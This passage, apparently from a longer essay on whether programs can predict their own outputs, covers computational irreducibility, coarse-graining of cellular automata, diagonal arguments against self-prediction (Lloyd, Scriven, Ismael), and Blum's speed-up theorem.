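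P here is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps, not the program P. The class NC contains the problems in P that many processors working together can solve in very few rounds, at most a power of the logarithm of the input's length. Rule 90 illustrates this, because all the cells can make each jump at once. P-complete problems are the hardest in P, in the sense that if one of them were in NC, all of P would be. According to *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete*, computer scientists believe such problems are inherently sequential, and would find it almost as surprising if NC equalled P as if P equalled NP.

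So P-completeness is evidence that Rule 110 has no shortcut like Rule 90's, which takes a few rounds in which all cells change at once. This evidence depends on the unproved belief that NC is smaller than P. It also concerns all starting rows together, and some are easy to predict, such as a row of zeros, which never changes.

P-completeness also does not show that one must go through every step. It ignores polynomial savings, such as a drop from n² steps to n, which would be a large success under the speed criterion. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) describes automata that take nᵏ steps to imitate n steps of a Turing machine, for any chosen k. With k = 3, such an automaton takes a million steps to imitate a hundred steps of the machine. Predicting the automaton is P-complete, yet on starting rows that encode the machine, one could predict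 it faster by running the machine directly.

A stronger conclusion about Rule 110 follows from the time hierarchy theorem, by which computers given substantially more time can compute more functions. Suppose a method could take any short description of a starting row and find any cell of Rule 110 after n steps in about as many steps as n has digits, as the digit test does for Rule 90 from a single 1. Since Rule 110 can simulate every Turing machine with only a polynomial slowdown, the method would find the results of enormously long computations in very little time, which would contradict the theorem. Exponential shortcuts for all starting rows are therefore impossible, whatever the truth about NC, though modest ones remain possible.

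The universality of Rule 110 does not imply that finding a cell's state requires simulating each step in sequence, although *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) draws that conclusion. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) still lists a rigorous proof that Rule 110 is irreducible as future work.

### Coarse questions about hard processes

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld argued that irreducibility matters less than it seems, because people rarely need every detail of a physical system. They tested this on all 256 elementary rules.

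Their method is to cut the row into blocks of N cells and replace each block by a single symbol, so that different blocks may receive the same symbol. The new symbols must then obey a rule of their own. If A is the original rule, B the new one and C the replacement of blocks by symbols, every starting row x has to satisfy

C(A applied N times to x) = B(C(x)).

Running the original rule for N steps and then blurring the result must give the same row as blurring first and running the new rule once. The match has to be exact, and blurring every block into the same symbol doesn't count.

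Rule 146 is Israeli and Goldenfeld's best example. It sets a cell to 1 when the cell and its two neighbours form the pattern 001, 100 or 111, and it produces rows that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three, writing 1 for the block 111 and 0 for every other block. The new symbols obey Rule 128, under which a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1. This works because three 1s in a row can only come from five 1s in a row one step earlier, and those five only from seven. After n steps, a given block of three is all 1s exactly when the 2n + 3 cells centred on it were all 1s at the start. For a million steps, that means looking at about two million cells instead of making about a trillion updates. A program that runs Rule 146 could use this to predict quickly whether a given block will be all 1s, even if it had no quick way to predict the value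 of an individual cell.

Israeli and Goldenfeld managed to coarse-grain 240 of the 256 rules, including members of all four classes into which Wolfram sorted automata by how complex they look. The 16 failures were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with their mirror images and the versions with 0 and 1 exchanged. Many of the 256 rules are simple, though, and a coarser description does not by itself satisfy the speed criterion. With blocks of three, the new rule covers three steps and three cells at a time, which cuts the number of updates by a constant factor of nine. The saving grows only if the new rule has a shortcut of its own, as Rule 128 does. Israeli and Goldenfeld likewise call a system predictable only if it, or some coarse version of it, is reducible.

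The results are limited for Rule 110, the case of most interest. With blocks of five, it coarse-grains to Rule 0, which turns everything into zeros. The pattern 01010 can appear in the starting row, but Rule 110 never produces it, so the answer to "is this block 01010?" is "no" from the first step onwards. This prediction is correct and instant but nearly useless. The other coarse versions of Rule 110 merge only some of the block patterns (one of the 64 with blocks of six), and the differences they drop have no effect on later steps anyway.

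They also describe an artificial automaton in which each cell holds a letter and a digit. The letters follow Rule 110 and the digits follow Rule 128, without affecting each other. Questions about the digits alone therefore have a shortcut, however hard the letters are to predict. This shows that a process can be arbitrarily hard to predict in full detail and still have a part that is easy to predict.

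Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, attributes the 16 failures to limited computing power and argues that almost every automaton can be coarse-grained if the blocks are large enough. The number of possible replacements grows so fast that they could search every replacement between elementary rules only for blocks of up to four. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, used a search that abandons hopeless replacements early, and covered blocks of up to seven on a laptop. Trying every replacement for blocks of seven, at a thousandth of a second each, would have taken around 10²⁸ years. They found 56 new pairs of rules, all with blocks of five or six, but nothing for the 16. It is not known whether larger blocks would work for those 16, or how to prove that none do.

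### Whether a prediction must repeat the inner steps

Krumm and Müller think speed is the wrong criterion for free will. They imagine a cook called John, who chooses each morning from thousands of possible breakfasts. Some days he remembers his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. Scientists scan John and his flat in the evening and lock the data in a safe with a powerful computer, which works out what he will choose. Krumm and Müller argue that whether the computer finishes before breakfast can't settle whether John chose freely. They think it depends on whether the computer had to reproduce his memories and feelings to predict the right breakfast. If every successful prediction has to do this, then John, understood as that pattern of thoughts, is the source of the choice wherever the pattern occurs. They call this computational sourcehood.

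For Turing machines, their conjecture is that a universal machine reproduces the output of most machines T by some form of step-by-step simulation. This can't be true of all T. Krumm and Müller describe a machine that takes an input of length k, computes the 2ᵏ-th prime number, and halts without output. For an input of 40 symbols, it has to find roughly the trillionth prime. But a universal machine that recognizes this machine's description can halt immediately and always be right. Adding unused internal states gives infinitely many machines with the same shortcut, so Krumm and Müller claim only that the conjecture holds for a sufficiently diverse collection of machines.

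The prime machine would do very well on the speed criterion. A self-model that contains only the sentence "it outputs nothing" correctly predicts the machine's output on every input with almost no computation, but it leaves out everything the machine spends its time doing.

Making the conjecture exact requires a definition of when a machine U contains a step-by-step simulation of T. A universal machine will rarely hold T's memory in its original form, so the definition needs a decoding map that computes the state of T from the state of U. Krumm and Müller first required this map to be simple, but found that no obvious meaning of "simple" works. If only the map that changes nothing counts as simple, almost no machine simulates any other. If every computable map counts, a clock that only makes one mark per step simulates every machine, because the map can count the marks and run T for that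 many steps itself. Limiting the map's running time doesn't solve this. After t steps the clock has made t marks, so even a map that takes only as long as it needs to read its data has time to run one step of T for each mark.

Krumm and Müller describe a universal machine that raises the opposite problem. It simulates T one step at a time, but encrypts all of T's working memory except the cell in use, with a key that takes exponentially long to compute, so no simple map could read T's state from it. The same trick seems to be a problem for Zwirn and Delahaye's definition, which covers every program for a function, including slow ones that scramble their intermediate data. Krumm and Müller summarize that definition as one about efficient programs, and this restriction probably avoids the problem.

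In their last attempt, Krumm and Müller dropped the requirement that the map be simple and instead required it to preserve structure, so that similar states of T correspond to similar states of U. The clock fails this test, at least with the most straightforward measure of similarity, because two states of T that differ in one symbol can require clocks that have run for very different times. Krumm and Müller couldn't say in general what should count as similar, and they left the conjecture unsettled.

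When a program predicts its own output, sourcehood is a separate matter from speed. An interpreter that works through the program's text repeats all the inner steps but answers too late to be useful, while the two-digit rule answers early without repeating any of them. Krumm and Müller may be right that timing is irrelevant to whether John is free, but it matters for self-knowledge, since a prediction that arrives after the event only gives the program information it could have got by waiting. The physicist Seth Lloyd bases his account of apparent free will on timing, with a theorem that no general method can always predict a decision before the decider reaches it.

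### Checking a result is not predicting it

Another way to avoid a long run is to check a certificate, a short piece of data that makes a result quick to confirm. This can at first look like a shortcut. Suppose a program decides whether a number is composite by dividing it by 2, 3, 4 and so on until a division comes out exactly. Given 8,633, it makes 87 divisions before it reaches 89 and answers "composite". Anyone who has been given 89 as a certificate can confirm the answer with one division. For a product of two twenty-digit primes, the program needs more than 10¹⁹ divisions, but the check still needs only one. Zwirn mentions a theorem by Leonid Levin about the large class of problems for which checking a solution is easier than producing one, and cryptographers can attach short certificates to long computations of almost any kind.

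A certificate lets a program confirm an answer in far fewer steps than the run took, but the program can't use it to predict what it will do. Somebody first had to obtain the 89, by running the program or by other work. If that work counts, the saving disappears unless the other work was itself a shortcut. If it doesn't count, the self-model meets the criterion by receiving the answer from outside. Certificates have other uses, such as convincing a second program of the result of a long run or checking that a memory fault hasn't changed that result.

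The proof of the two-digit rule also has to be found, which is harder than checking it. But the proof, a few lines of algebra, establishes the result of every run of P, including runs on inputs nobody has tried, whereas the number 89 does so for only one run of the factor-finding program.

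## The diagonal argument against self-prediction

The two-digit rule can predict P's output partly because the prediction doesn't affect P's loop. If P applied the rule first and then gave the other answer, the rule would be wrong every time. A diagonal argument extends this to every predictor with a time limit.

### The contrarian program

Let M be a predictor that receives the text of a program and an input n, and tries to tell whether the program will output "even" or "odd". M has t(n) steps in which to answer, where t(n) is a limit that is itself easy to compute. The contrarian program, P*, does the following on input n:

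1. It obtains its own text, as Kleene's recursion theorem allows.
2. It runs M on this text and n until M answers or has used up t(n) steps.
3. If M has answered "even", it outputs "odd". Otherwise it outputs "even".

P* always stops, because it runs M for a limited time. If M answers "even" or "odd" within the limit, P* outputs the other, so M is wrong. If M gives no answer in time, P* outputs "even", which M may still answer later, but only after the limit. So M cannot predict P* both correctly and within the limit on any input.

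The proof requires both that P* has time to run M and that it acts on the result. If P* had to finish in far fewer steps than M is allowed, M could run P* to completion and report the output. If P* ran M but ignored the answer, M might well be right. P* takes longer than M because it has to assemble its own text and then simulate M step by step. The argument therefore concerns predictors that are faster than the program they predict, which is the kind the speed criterion requires.

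The diagonal argument implies little about any one program. It shows that every predictor fails on some program, but it does not produce a program that defeats every predictor. For example, let M be a crude predictor that ignores the program's text and applies the two-digit rule to n. M is always right about P. The P* built from M gives the opposite of P's answer on every input, including "odd" for one billion. A second predictor, M′, is right about P* on every input because it runs M and reverses the answer. M′ would fail on a new contrarian built from it, but that contrarian reverses a reversal, so it gives the same outputs as P, and M predicts it perfectly.

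P* could store M′ and use it as a self-model. Suppose P* counts to n before it answers. On an input of one billion, P* takes over a billion steps, while M′ reads 30 binary digits. M′ is faster only because it skips a useless count, but the example shows that a contrarian program can correctly predict its own output much faster than it produces it, although it can't act on that prediction the way it acts on M's.

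*Uncomputability and free will* (2012) builds a similar program to represent an agent who falsifies predictions about herself. It considers the reply that a more detailed algorithm could take her reaction into account, and concludes that in general no algorithm can predict how an agent will behave. The qualification "in general" is essential because M′ correctly predicts P* by taking its reaction into account, although it cannot do the same for every program.

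### Lloyd's table of deciders

Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, uses a diagonal argument to explain why people feel that their decisions are open until they make them. He calls anything that takes in a problem and issues a decision a decider, and models each decider as a Turing machine that answers yes or no. With no deadline, the undecidability of the halting problem rules out a general method for telling what a decider will decide, or whether it will decide at all. But that result assumes unlimited time and memory, so Lloyd adds a deadline and counts a missing answer as no, just as a dog that has not decided to flee by a certain point has to fight.

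For deciders with a deadline he adapts the time hierarchy theorem of Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, the theorem that ruled out exponential shortcuts for Rule 110. The proof goes as follows:

1. Number the deciders and the problems. Decider d has T(|d| + |k|) steps for problem k, where |d| and |k| are the lengths of the two numbers in bits and T is an increasing function.
2. Let f(d, k) be 1 if decider d answers yes to problem k in time, and 0 if it answers no or is still running at the deadline. The values of f form a table with a row for each decider and a column for each problem.
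3. Let g(k) = NOT f(k, k). This takes the diagonal of the table and flips each entry.
4. Suppose some program computes f within the time limit. Another program can then compute g within the limit, by running the first on (k, k) and flipping the answer.
5. That makes g one of the deciders, so it has a number, which we can also call g. Row g of the table contains g's own answers, so g(g) = f(g, g).
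6. But step 3 defines g(g) as NOT f(g, g). This is a contradiction, so no program computes f within the limit.

Here is how the top corner of such a table might look, with the diagonal in bold and g underneath:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Decider 2 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| Decider 3 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 |
| Decider 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** |
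| g | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row differs from decider 1 on problem 1, from decider 2 on problem 2, and so on down the table, so it can't be the row of any decider that meets the deadline.

Lloyd presents this as a sketch, and step 4 leaves out the few steps needed to copy k and flip the answer. Strictly, the argument shows that no program computes f with that many steps to spare. A slower program can easily compute f by running decider d with a clock. Hartmanis and Stearns showed that about T² steps are enough for g. On machines with two or more tapes, a better simulation needs only about T log T. For a limit of one billion steps, ignoring constant factors, that is about 30 billion steps instead of a billion billion.

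### What the table does not prove

The proof fully supports one of Lloyd's conclusions, that any general method for finding out what deciders decide must sometimes take longer than the decider. He also makes the stronger claims that there is no shortcut through a decision-making process, and that anyone who wants to predict a decision must do, "on average", at least as much computation as the decider.

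P is a counterexample to the first of these. It is a decider for whether the total is even, and the two-digit rule gives each of its answers early. The contradiction arises only for a program that computes every row of the table, including the one that would belong to g, so a program that computes only P's row can be as fast as one likes.

The proof also doesn't cover the average case. For that, Lloyd would have to specify how often each decider and each problem comes up. Suppose a fast method got the whole diagonal wrong in a table of 1,000 deciders and 1,000 problems, and everything else right. It would fail in 1,000 of the 1,000,000 cells. The diagonal argument neither shows that such a method exists nor rules one out. A story in Lloyd's appendix even suggests that predicting a decision can take less effort than making it. For years he would study the menu at Josie's, a restaurant in Santa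 Fe, for a long time and then order the half plate of chile rellenos. He felt that anything was possible until he chose, but his wife always knew what he would order, probably with less effort than he put in.

Lloyd then lets his deciders answer questions about themselves. Each gets a second input, which can hold any decider's description, including its own, and it can simulate the decider described. He applies the diagonal argument again and concludes that "it is less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself." This is true of step-by-step simulation, but the argument still considers all the deciders together, so it rules out only a fast method that works for every one of them.

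The same gap affects the test for free will in Lloyd's title, in which a decider answers four questions about itself. Is it a decider? Does it use reasoning that a computer could simulate? Can it simulate its own behaviour, at least in part? Can it predict its own decisions beforehand? Lloyd writes that anyone who answers yes to all four is lying. If P had a copy of its text, a universal machine and the two-digit rule, it could truthfully answer yes to the first three. It could also answer yes to the fourth about its decisions on whether totals are even, but not about every computation it could run on its universal machine.

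### A second machine with slightly more time

Lloyd cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson for the view that proofs of uncomputability often matter less for real behaviour than the number of steps a computation takes. The contrarian has only a small advantage in steps. M fails because it gets t steps while P* gets somewhat more, and a second machine with slightly more computing power than P* can remove this advantage.

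Suppose P* needs 30 seconds on its own computer. A copy of P* started at the same time on a computer twice as fast gives the same output 15 seconds earlier. P* cannot make this prediction wrong, because it contains M and not the second computer. The prediction is exact and requires no insight into how P* works. To make it fail, somebody would have to send the result to P* and rewrite P* to reverse it, which would make P* a different program.

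So the diagonal argument gives no reason to call P* unpredictable, because whether a predictor succeeds depends on whether it uses more computation than P*.

### Scriven's chooser

The philosopher Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, wanted to show that some human choices are unpredictable in principle, even for somebody with perfect information. His argument has three premises about a person who has to choose and a rational predictor who is trying to infer the choice:

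1. The chooser picks rationally among two or more options and is able to take any of them.
2. The chooser gains more by surprising the predictor than by getting the best option instead of the worst.
3. The chooser knows what information the predictor has, and can work out everything it implies about the choice before having to choose.

The second premise makes the chooser what Scriven calls contrapredictive. If an omelette is worth 5 to somebody and porridge 3, surprise must be worth more than 2 for them to choose porridge when an omelette was predicted. If surprise is worth 3, unexpected porridge is worth 6, more than the predicted omelette's 5.

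Suppose the predictor's information implies, correctly, that the chooser will take the omelette. The chooser can work out the same prediction (the third premise) and then takes the porridge (the second premise), which makes the prediction false. Scriven concludes that the information implies either a false prediction or none. He compares this to Gödel's theorem, by which a stronger system of axioms proves more statements but always leaves others unprovable. He thinks that learning more about a person likewise makes new predictions possible but always leaves others impossible.

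Scriven offers an experiment to answer the objection that no one can really do the opposite of whatever an all-knowing psychologist predicts. One person guesses aloud whether another will turn his head left or right, and the other turns it the opposite way. An all-knowing psychologist would also have had to predict left or right, so each guess had an even chance of matching that prediction. After ten rounds, the chance that no guess matched is 1 in 1,024. The experiment shows, unsurprisingly, that a person can disobey a prediction he hears. But Scriven's third premise requires that he can work out the predictor's conclusion without being told, and the experiment doesn't show this.

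Another objection is that the chooser's habit is predictable, since he always does something other than what the predictor expects. An onlooker who knows the prediction can infer the choice when there are two options, but can rule out only one option when there are five. Scriven adds that the chooser could also defeat the onlooker if he knows what the onlooker knows, but that he can prove at most one predictor fewer than he has options wrong. In a choice among five breakfasts, four predictors could all be wrong, but a fifth who named the remaining breakfast would be right.

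### The missing premise

A year later, Lewis and Richardson pointed out in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* that Scriven needed an unstated premise. His conclusion is interesting only if the predictor does as well as anyone could, because otherwise the failure shows merely that this predictor was not good enough. The predictor therefore needs perfect knowledge, perfect reliability and enough computation to finish. The chooser, whom they call the avoider, needs the same three things to duplicate the prediction and then violate it.

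Both can have the knowledge and the reliability. The trouble is the computation, because the amount each needs depends on how much the other does. Lewis and Richardson give the name Compatibility Premise to the assumption that there is some pair of amounts with which both can finish. In the simplest case, each has to go through the other's whole calculation and then take at least one more step. If p is the number of steps available to the predictor and a the number available to the avoider, then

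the predictor finishes only if p ≥ a + 1,
the avoider finishes only if a ≥ p + 1.

The predictor and the avoider can't both have enough steps to run each other to the end. If the predictor has 1,000 steps and the avoider has 900, the predictor finishes, but the avoider runs out of steps before it gets the result, so the prediction is correct. If the avoider has 1,100 steps, the predictor runs out of steps and has to guess.

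This is only an illustration. Lewis and Richardson's argument is more general and does not assume that each must repeat the other's steps in full. If both could finish, a flawless calculation from complete data would give a false result. Scriven concludes that the choice is unpredictable, while Lewis and Richardson conclude that the two can't both finish. Their reading seems better, because nothing else in the argument supports the premise that both can.

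They think people overlook the premise because "both can do enough to finish" has two meanings. It can mean that for any avoider, some predictor has enough computation, and for any predictor, some avoider has enough. It can also mean that one predictor and one avoider each have enough against the other. The first is true but doesn't imply the second, just as every whole number has a larger one but no two numbers are each larger than the other.

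A predictor could make a prediction and then reverse it, as M′ does. Lewis and Richardson argue that the number of reversals makes no difference, because the avoider duplicates the final prediction. This is correct as long as the avoider is able to duplicate it. P* cannot duplicate the final prediction of M′, because P* runs only M.

Scriven could instead allow the avoider unlimited computation and let him delay his choice until he has either duplicated the prediction or found that the predictor can't finish. But if the avoider can be unlimited, so can the predictor. If either finished, the other could eventually finish too, which would make the Compatibility Premise true, so if the premise is false, both must calculate forever. Lewis and Richardson grant that an avoider may have any finite limit, but they don't grant that endless calculation is possible, even in principle.

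The contrarian program P* does not need the Compatibility Premise, because we fix M and its time limit first and then give P* more time. Lewis and Richardson accept that for every possible predictor there is an avoider that defeats it, but Scriven wanted a single avoider that no possible predictor could predict.

Their objection has less force when a program predicts itself, because the program is both predictor and avoider, and its run includes every step its self-model takes. If the program waits for its self-model's answer and then does the opposite, it always has enough computation to get the prediction. Giving the self-model more steps doesn't help, because the program's run gets longer too. Having the self-model simulate the whole program, itself included, doesn't help either, because that simulation never ends. A program that has to answer eventually therefore needs a rule for what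 to do if its self-model gives no answer, such as the "otherwise" in the third step of P*.

### Predictors inside and outside the system

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, observes that Scriven's version led to a debate about whether the predictor could calculate fast enough to get ahead. I. J. Good's 1971 contribution, for instance, was titled "Free Will and Speed of Computation". Ismael's own version avoids the question of speed by forcing the predictor to reveal its prediction. She imagines a box with a red and a green light. Someone enters a prediction of which light will flash, and the box flashes the other one. However much time and computing power the predictor has, its prediction still comes before the flash and helps to cause it.

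A box with two lights can react to a prediction in only four ways:

| Reaction | Flash after "green" | Flash after "red" | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| always green | green | green | "green" |
| always red | red | red | "red" |
| obeys | green | red | either |
| contradicts | red | green | none |

If h(p) is the flash that follows the prediction p, then a revealed prediction is correct only if p = h(p). Of the four boxes, only the contradicting one has no solution to this equation. Feedback therefore prevents self-prediction only when every possible prediction leads to a flash other than the one predicted. With three lights, the box can react in 27 ways, and in 8 of them no prediction comes true.

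Ismael finds the obedient case just as instructive. If a machine is asked what answer it is about to display, whatever it displays is correct. She thinks a decision resembles such a self-fulfilling prediction. Other people may find it hard to predict what someone will decide, but that person can know the decision simply by making it. A program could know its next output just as trivially, by fixing the output and reporting it. The report would be correct but wouldn't require a self-model, so it wouldn't help the program meet any of the three criteria.

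She also criticizes Lloyd. In her view, people cannot predict their own decisions because they could respond to any prediction by making it false, so limits on computation are irrelevant. Even a solution to the halting problem would only give the decider one more piece of information to act on. This seems right about somebody who is about to choose. Lloyd's table still shows how much time a general method needs, which her box does not.

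An observer can predict the box if the prediction never reaches it. If someone inside the room enters "green", an outside observer who knows this can predict "red" with certainty. Ismael calls this prediction from without. Someone outside a deterministic universe who knew its total state and laws could calculate everything that will happen in it, including the mistaken predictions of those inside.

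Ismael argues that a predictor inside the universe could never have the same complete information, so feedback is not the only reason it fails. In Newton's physics, recorded events never fix the future on their own, because something unrecorded could always interfere. The predictor would also need to know that the record is complete, which no amount of recording can establish. In relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so what happens here tomorrow can depend on distant events that nothing here today could have registered.

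The philosophers Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers use the puzzle to argue that people in a deterministic universe keep a "take-it-or-leave-it control" over predictions revealed to them. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) rejects larger conclusions of this kind and argues that the paradox has no bearing on whether deterministic systems are predictable. This is surely correct for prediction from outside the system, since the box that contradicts its prediction is as deterministic and as simple as the box that matches it.

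For programs, the dispute over information hardly matters. A program that runs without outside interference can have access to its own complete text and input, which determine everything it does, so Ismael's point about distant events doesn't apply. Feedback is still an obstacle to self-prediction. An outside predictor is therefore any other program whose answers the first never reads, even if both run on the same computer.

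### Universal predictors that are too slow

*Strong Determinism vs. Computability* (Calude, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) quotes notes by Rudy Rucker on Gödel's view that a complete theory of oneself need not lead to contradiction. Gödel thought that a complete theory of a person's behaviour should be possible. Since a mischievous person who learned the theory could act against it, Gödel concluded that it exists but that no mischievous person will ever learn it. He saw no conflict between free will and knowing exactly what one will do, because people don't deliberately do the opposite of what they want.

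Calude and colleagues give a proof that doesn't need a program built to do the opposite of what is predicted. They assume that a universal machine U can predict every computation, including its own, by producing the same result in fewer steps. For any output U can produce, there is an input with which U produces it fastest. If U takes 500 steps on that input, the assumption requires another input with which U gives the same output in 499 steps or fewer, which is impossible because 500 was the minimum. Every universal predictor is therefore too slow to predict some of its own actions.

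The proof is sound, but it only excludes a predictor that is faster than every computation, including its own fastest, which is close to saying that no one can beat the fastest method. It doesn't rule out U predicting its slower computations, and most runs of most programs are far from the fastest way to their result. For example, P takes a billion steps to reach an "even" that it could have printed at once. Calude and colleagues go well beyond what they have proved when they say that their argument suggests prediction by algorithm is impossible even in a deterministic universe with computable laws.

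Some short programs run for an extremely long time before they stop. The longest such running time for programs of n bits grows faster than any computable function of n, so no computable time limit based only on a program's length is long enough for every program that eventually stops. This makes it hard to know how long to wait for an unfamiliar program. Still, a long run can have an easily predictable result. For example, Krumm and Müller's machine searches for an enormous prime and outputs nothing.

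### A claimed limit from chaos

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, claims that no agent can determine in general how far ahead it can predict. The argument combines Gödel's incompleteness theorem with chaos, the rapid growth of small errors in some deterministic systems. If the error starts at ε and grows at least as fast as Cεe^(λt), where C and λ are positive constants, then it exceeds a tolerance δ after at most

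T(ε) = (1/λ) log(δ / Cε).

With an initial error of one millionth, a tolerance of 1, C = 1 and a λ of 0.5 per hour, the limit is about 27.6 hours. Measurements a thousand times as precise extend it by only about 13.8 hours. This part is standard and correct.

Ganguly's new claim is that a consistent reasoning system cannot compute the agent's exact horizon for arbitrary chaotic environments, but the proof is only a sketch with important steps missing. The sketch connects the problem to the halting problem on the grounds that the system would have to check its predictor at every future time. But the formula already gives a time after which the predictions fail, so checking one environment need not go on forever, although there may be infinitely many starting states to consider. To derive the claim from the halting problem, Ganguly would need a way to turn any program into an environment whose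 horizon shows whether the program stops, which the sketch does not provide.

The appeal to Gödel has a similar gap. A consistent system that can express arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, but it may still prove that a particular predictor's error stays below a particular bound. Ganguly argues that because there are infinitely many possible agents, at least one must face a true statement of this kind that it cannot prove, but the number of agents alone does not establish this.

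A theorem along these lines may well be true, since a deterministic environment can contain a universal computer. It would rule out any single method that works for all environments, but a particular agent could still know its horizon in a particular environment. The growth of measurement errors is a different obstacle from the contrarian program, because P receives its input as an exact whole number, so it has no initial error that could grow.

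### Effects on the three criteria

Let D be a program with a self-model S. On each input, D runs S to predict D's own output and waits up to a fixed time limit for the prediction. D then outputs the opposite of the prediction, or "even" if there is none. S can therefore never predict D's output both correctly and within the limit, so D fails the speed criterion for that query with S as its self-model.

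D can still have a short description. "D outputs the opposite of S's answer" describes D accurately and completely, except for what D does when S gives no answer, and D's full text is barely longer than S's. If S contains padding or repetition, a compressor can shorten both. Limits on compression, such as Chaitin's theorem about elegant programs, do not depend on anyone acting on a prediction.

Other queries can also have fast and correct answers. S can correctly predict that D always stops and about how many steps it will take. S may also be able to answer whether half of D's outputs are "even", unless D adjusts its outputs to make the answer false. Scriven noted that a contrapredictive person can falsify statistical predictions as easily as single ones. If the predictor concludes that someone will choose from the first half of a menu 70 per cent of the time, that person can do so 30 per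 cent of the time instead.

The diagonal argument also allows correct answers about changes to D. Suppose S is asked what D would output if someone replaced S's answer to the original query with "odd". S can correctly reply "even", because D reverses only the answer to the original query. If someone deleted the line that reverses the answer, D would output whatever S predicted, so S could truthfully answer either "even" or "odd".

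## Programs with no fastest version, and the trade between length and speed

The diagonal argument produces programs that a given self-model cannot predict in time. Speed-up theorems present the opposite difficulty, because they describe functions for which a faster self-model always exists. The simplest of these theorems applies to every Turing machine.

### Constant factors

Suppose a Turing machine uses the three symbols 0, 1 and blank. Another machine can do the same computation by treating each block of 60 neighbouring symbols as a single symbol of a much larger alphabet. The original machine moves at most 60 cells in 60 steps, so it stays within the current block and the blocks on either side. The new machine needs about six steps to read those three blocks and write what they will contain 60 steps later. After a first pass to recode the input, it is therefore ten times as fast, and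 larger blocks can speed it up by any constant factor. *Linear Speed-Up, Information Vicinity, and Finite-State Machines* credits this linear speed-up theorem to Hartmanis and Stearns. The faster program is longer because it needs instructions for handling the 3⁶⁰ possible blocks, or about 4 × 10²⁸.

This requires no knowledge of the original machine's task, so the speed criterion compares growth rates and ignores constant factors. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, calls the use of this theorem "cheating somewhat" and prevents it by timing all programs on one fixed machine.

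### Blum's speed-up theorem

Manuel Blum's theorem of 1967 allows gains of any computable size. Write t_p(n) for the number of steps that program p takes on input n. For every computable function r, there is a computable function f such that:

> for every program p that computes f, there is a program q that also computes f, with r(t_q(n)) ≤ t_p(n) for all but finitely many n.

The function f depends on the choice of r, and the faster program q depends on p. The exceptions can also differ for each pair of programs. As van Emde Boas points out in *Ten Years of Speedup* (1975), a program that becomes faster only for inputs beyond 10¹⁰⁰⁰ is worthless in practice.

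If r(x) is 2ˣ, then q takes at most the logarithm (to base 2) of the number of steps p takes. But q is itself a program for f, so it has a faster replacement too. Take an input that is not an exception for any of the first three replacements, and suppose p needs 2^(2^(2^1000)) steps on it:

| Program | Steps on this input, at most |
|---|---|
| p | 2^(2^(2^1000)) |
| first replacement | 2^(2^1000) |
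| second replacement | 2^1000, or about 10³⁰¹ |
| third replacement | 1,000 |

The third replacement has a faster one as well, although this particular input may be one of its exceptions.

Blum proved the theorem for any measure of resource use that meets two conditions. The measure must be defined for a program and an input exactly when the program stops on that input, and it must be possible to check whether its value equals a given number. Steps and memory both qualify. To show how little the hardware matters, Hartmanis and Hopcroft, in *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity*, compare an extremely fast computer with one that performs a single operation every hundred years. For a suitable function f, every program that computes f on the fast computer has a counterpart on the slow one that finishes sooner on all large enough inputs.

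### How the construction works

Hartmanis and Hopcroft give a fairly simple proof, which measures cost in memory cells because a program can use the same cells again for one calculation after another. They number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and define a rapidly growing series of limits:

h(1) = 1, h(n) = r(h(n − 1)) + 1.

When r(x) is 2ˣ, the limits are 1, 3, 9, 513 and then a number with 155 digits. To find f(n) for n greater than 1, one goes through the inputs in order up to n and does the following for each:

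1. Look for the lowest-numbered program i, with i less than n, that is not yet crossed out and stops on input n using fewer than h(n − i) cells.
2. If there is one, make f(n) its output plus 1, and cross it out.
3. If there is none, make f(n) equal to 0.

This ensures that every program i for f needs at least h(n − i) cells on all large inputs. If program i used fewer on infinitely many inputs, the procedure would eventually reach it and give f a value different from the program's output.

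Programs with higher numbers have lower limits, which makes a faster program possible. For any number k, there is an input v after which the procedure crosses out none of the first k programs. A faster program can store the values of f up to v and a list of the programs crossed out by then. Beyond v, it skips the first k programs and simulates only the later ones, which takes at most h(n − k) cells. Setting k to i + 1 beats program i, because the new program needs at most h(n − i − 1) cells and program i needs at least h(n − i), which is more than r(h(n − i − 1)).

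So the faster program uses the same method as the slower one, but saves work by storing the fact that certain programs will never be crossed out. The slower program has to keep checking those programs.

For a program that computes such a function, some self-model always meets the speed criterion for queries about the program's output. One self-model takes at most the logarithm of the program's running time, but for every self-model there is a faster one. Meyer and Fischer (1972), in *Computational speed-up by effective operators*, conclude that one cannot in general equate a function's complexity with the running time of its fastest program. Hartmanis and Hopcroft instead classify functions by whether some program computes them within a given limit.

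### Finding the faster program

A program may be unable to find a faster self-model even when one exists. The construction requires v, which nobody can compute in general, because the procedure might always cross out another of the first k programs later. In his 1967 paper, Blum claimed that the speed-up was not effective, meaning that no computable procedure could turn each program for f into a much faster one. According to van Emde Boas, this did not follow from the result Blum had proved, and Blum acknowledged the mistake in 1971 and gave a correct proof. Van Emde Boas also lists results on this question by Meyer and Fischer, who had extended speed-up to gains that depend on the whole running time. For some functions, for example, q is so much faster than p that t_q(t_q(n)) is at most t_p(n) for almost all n.

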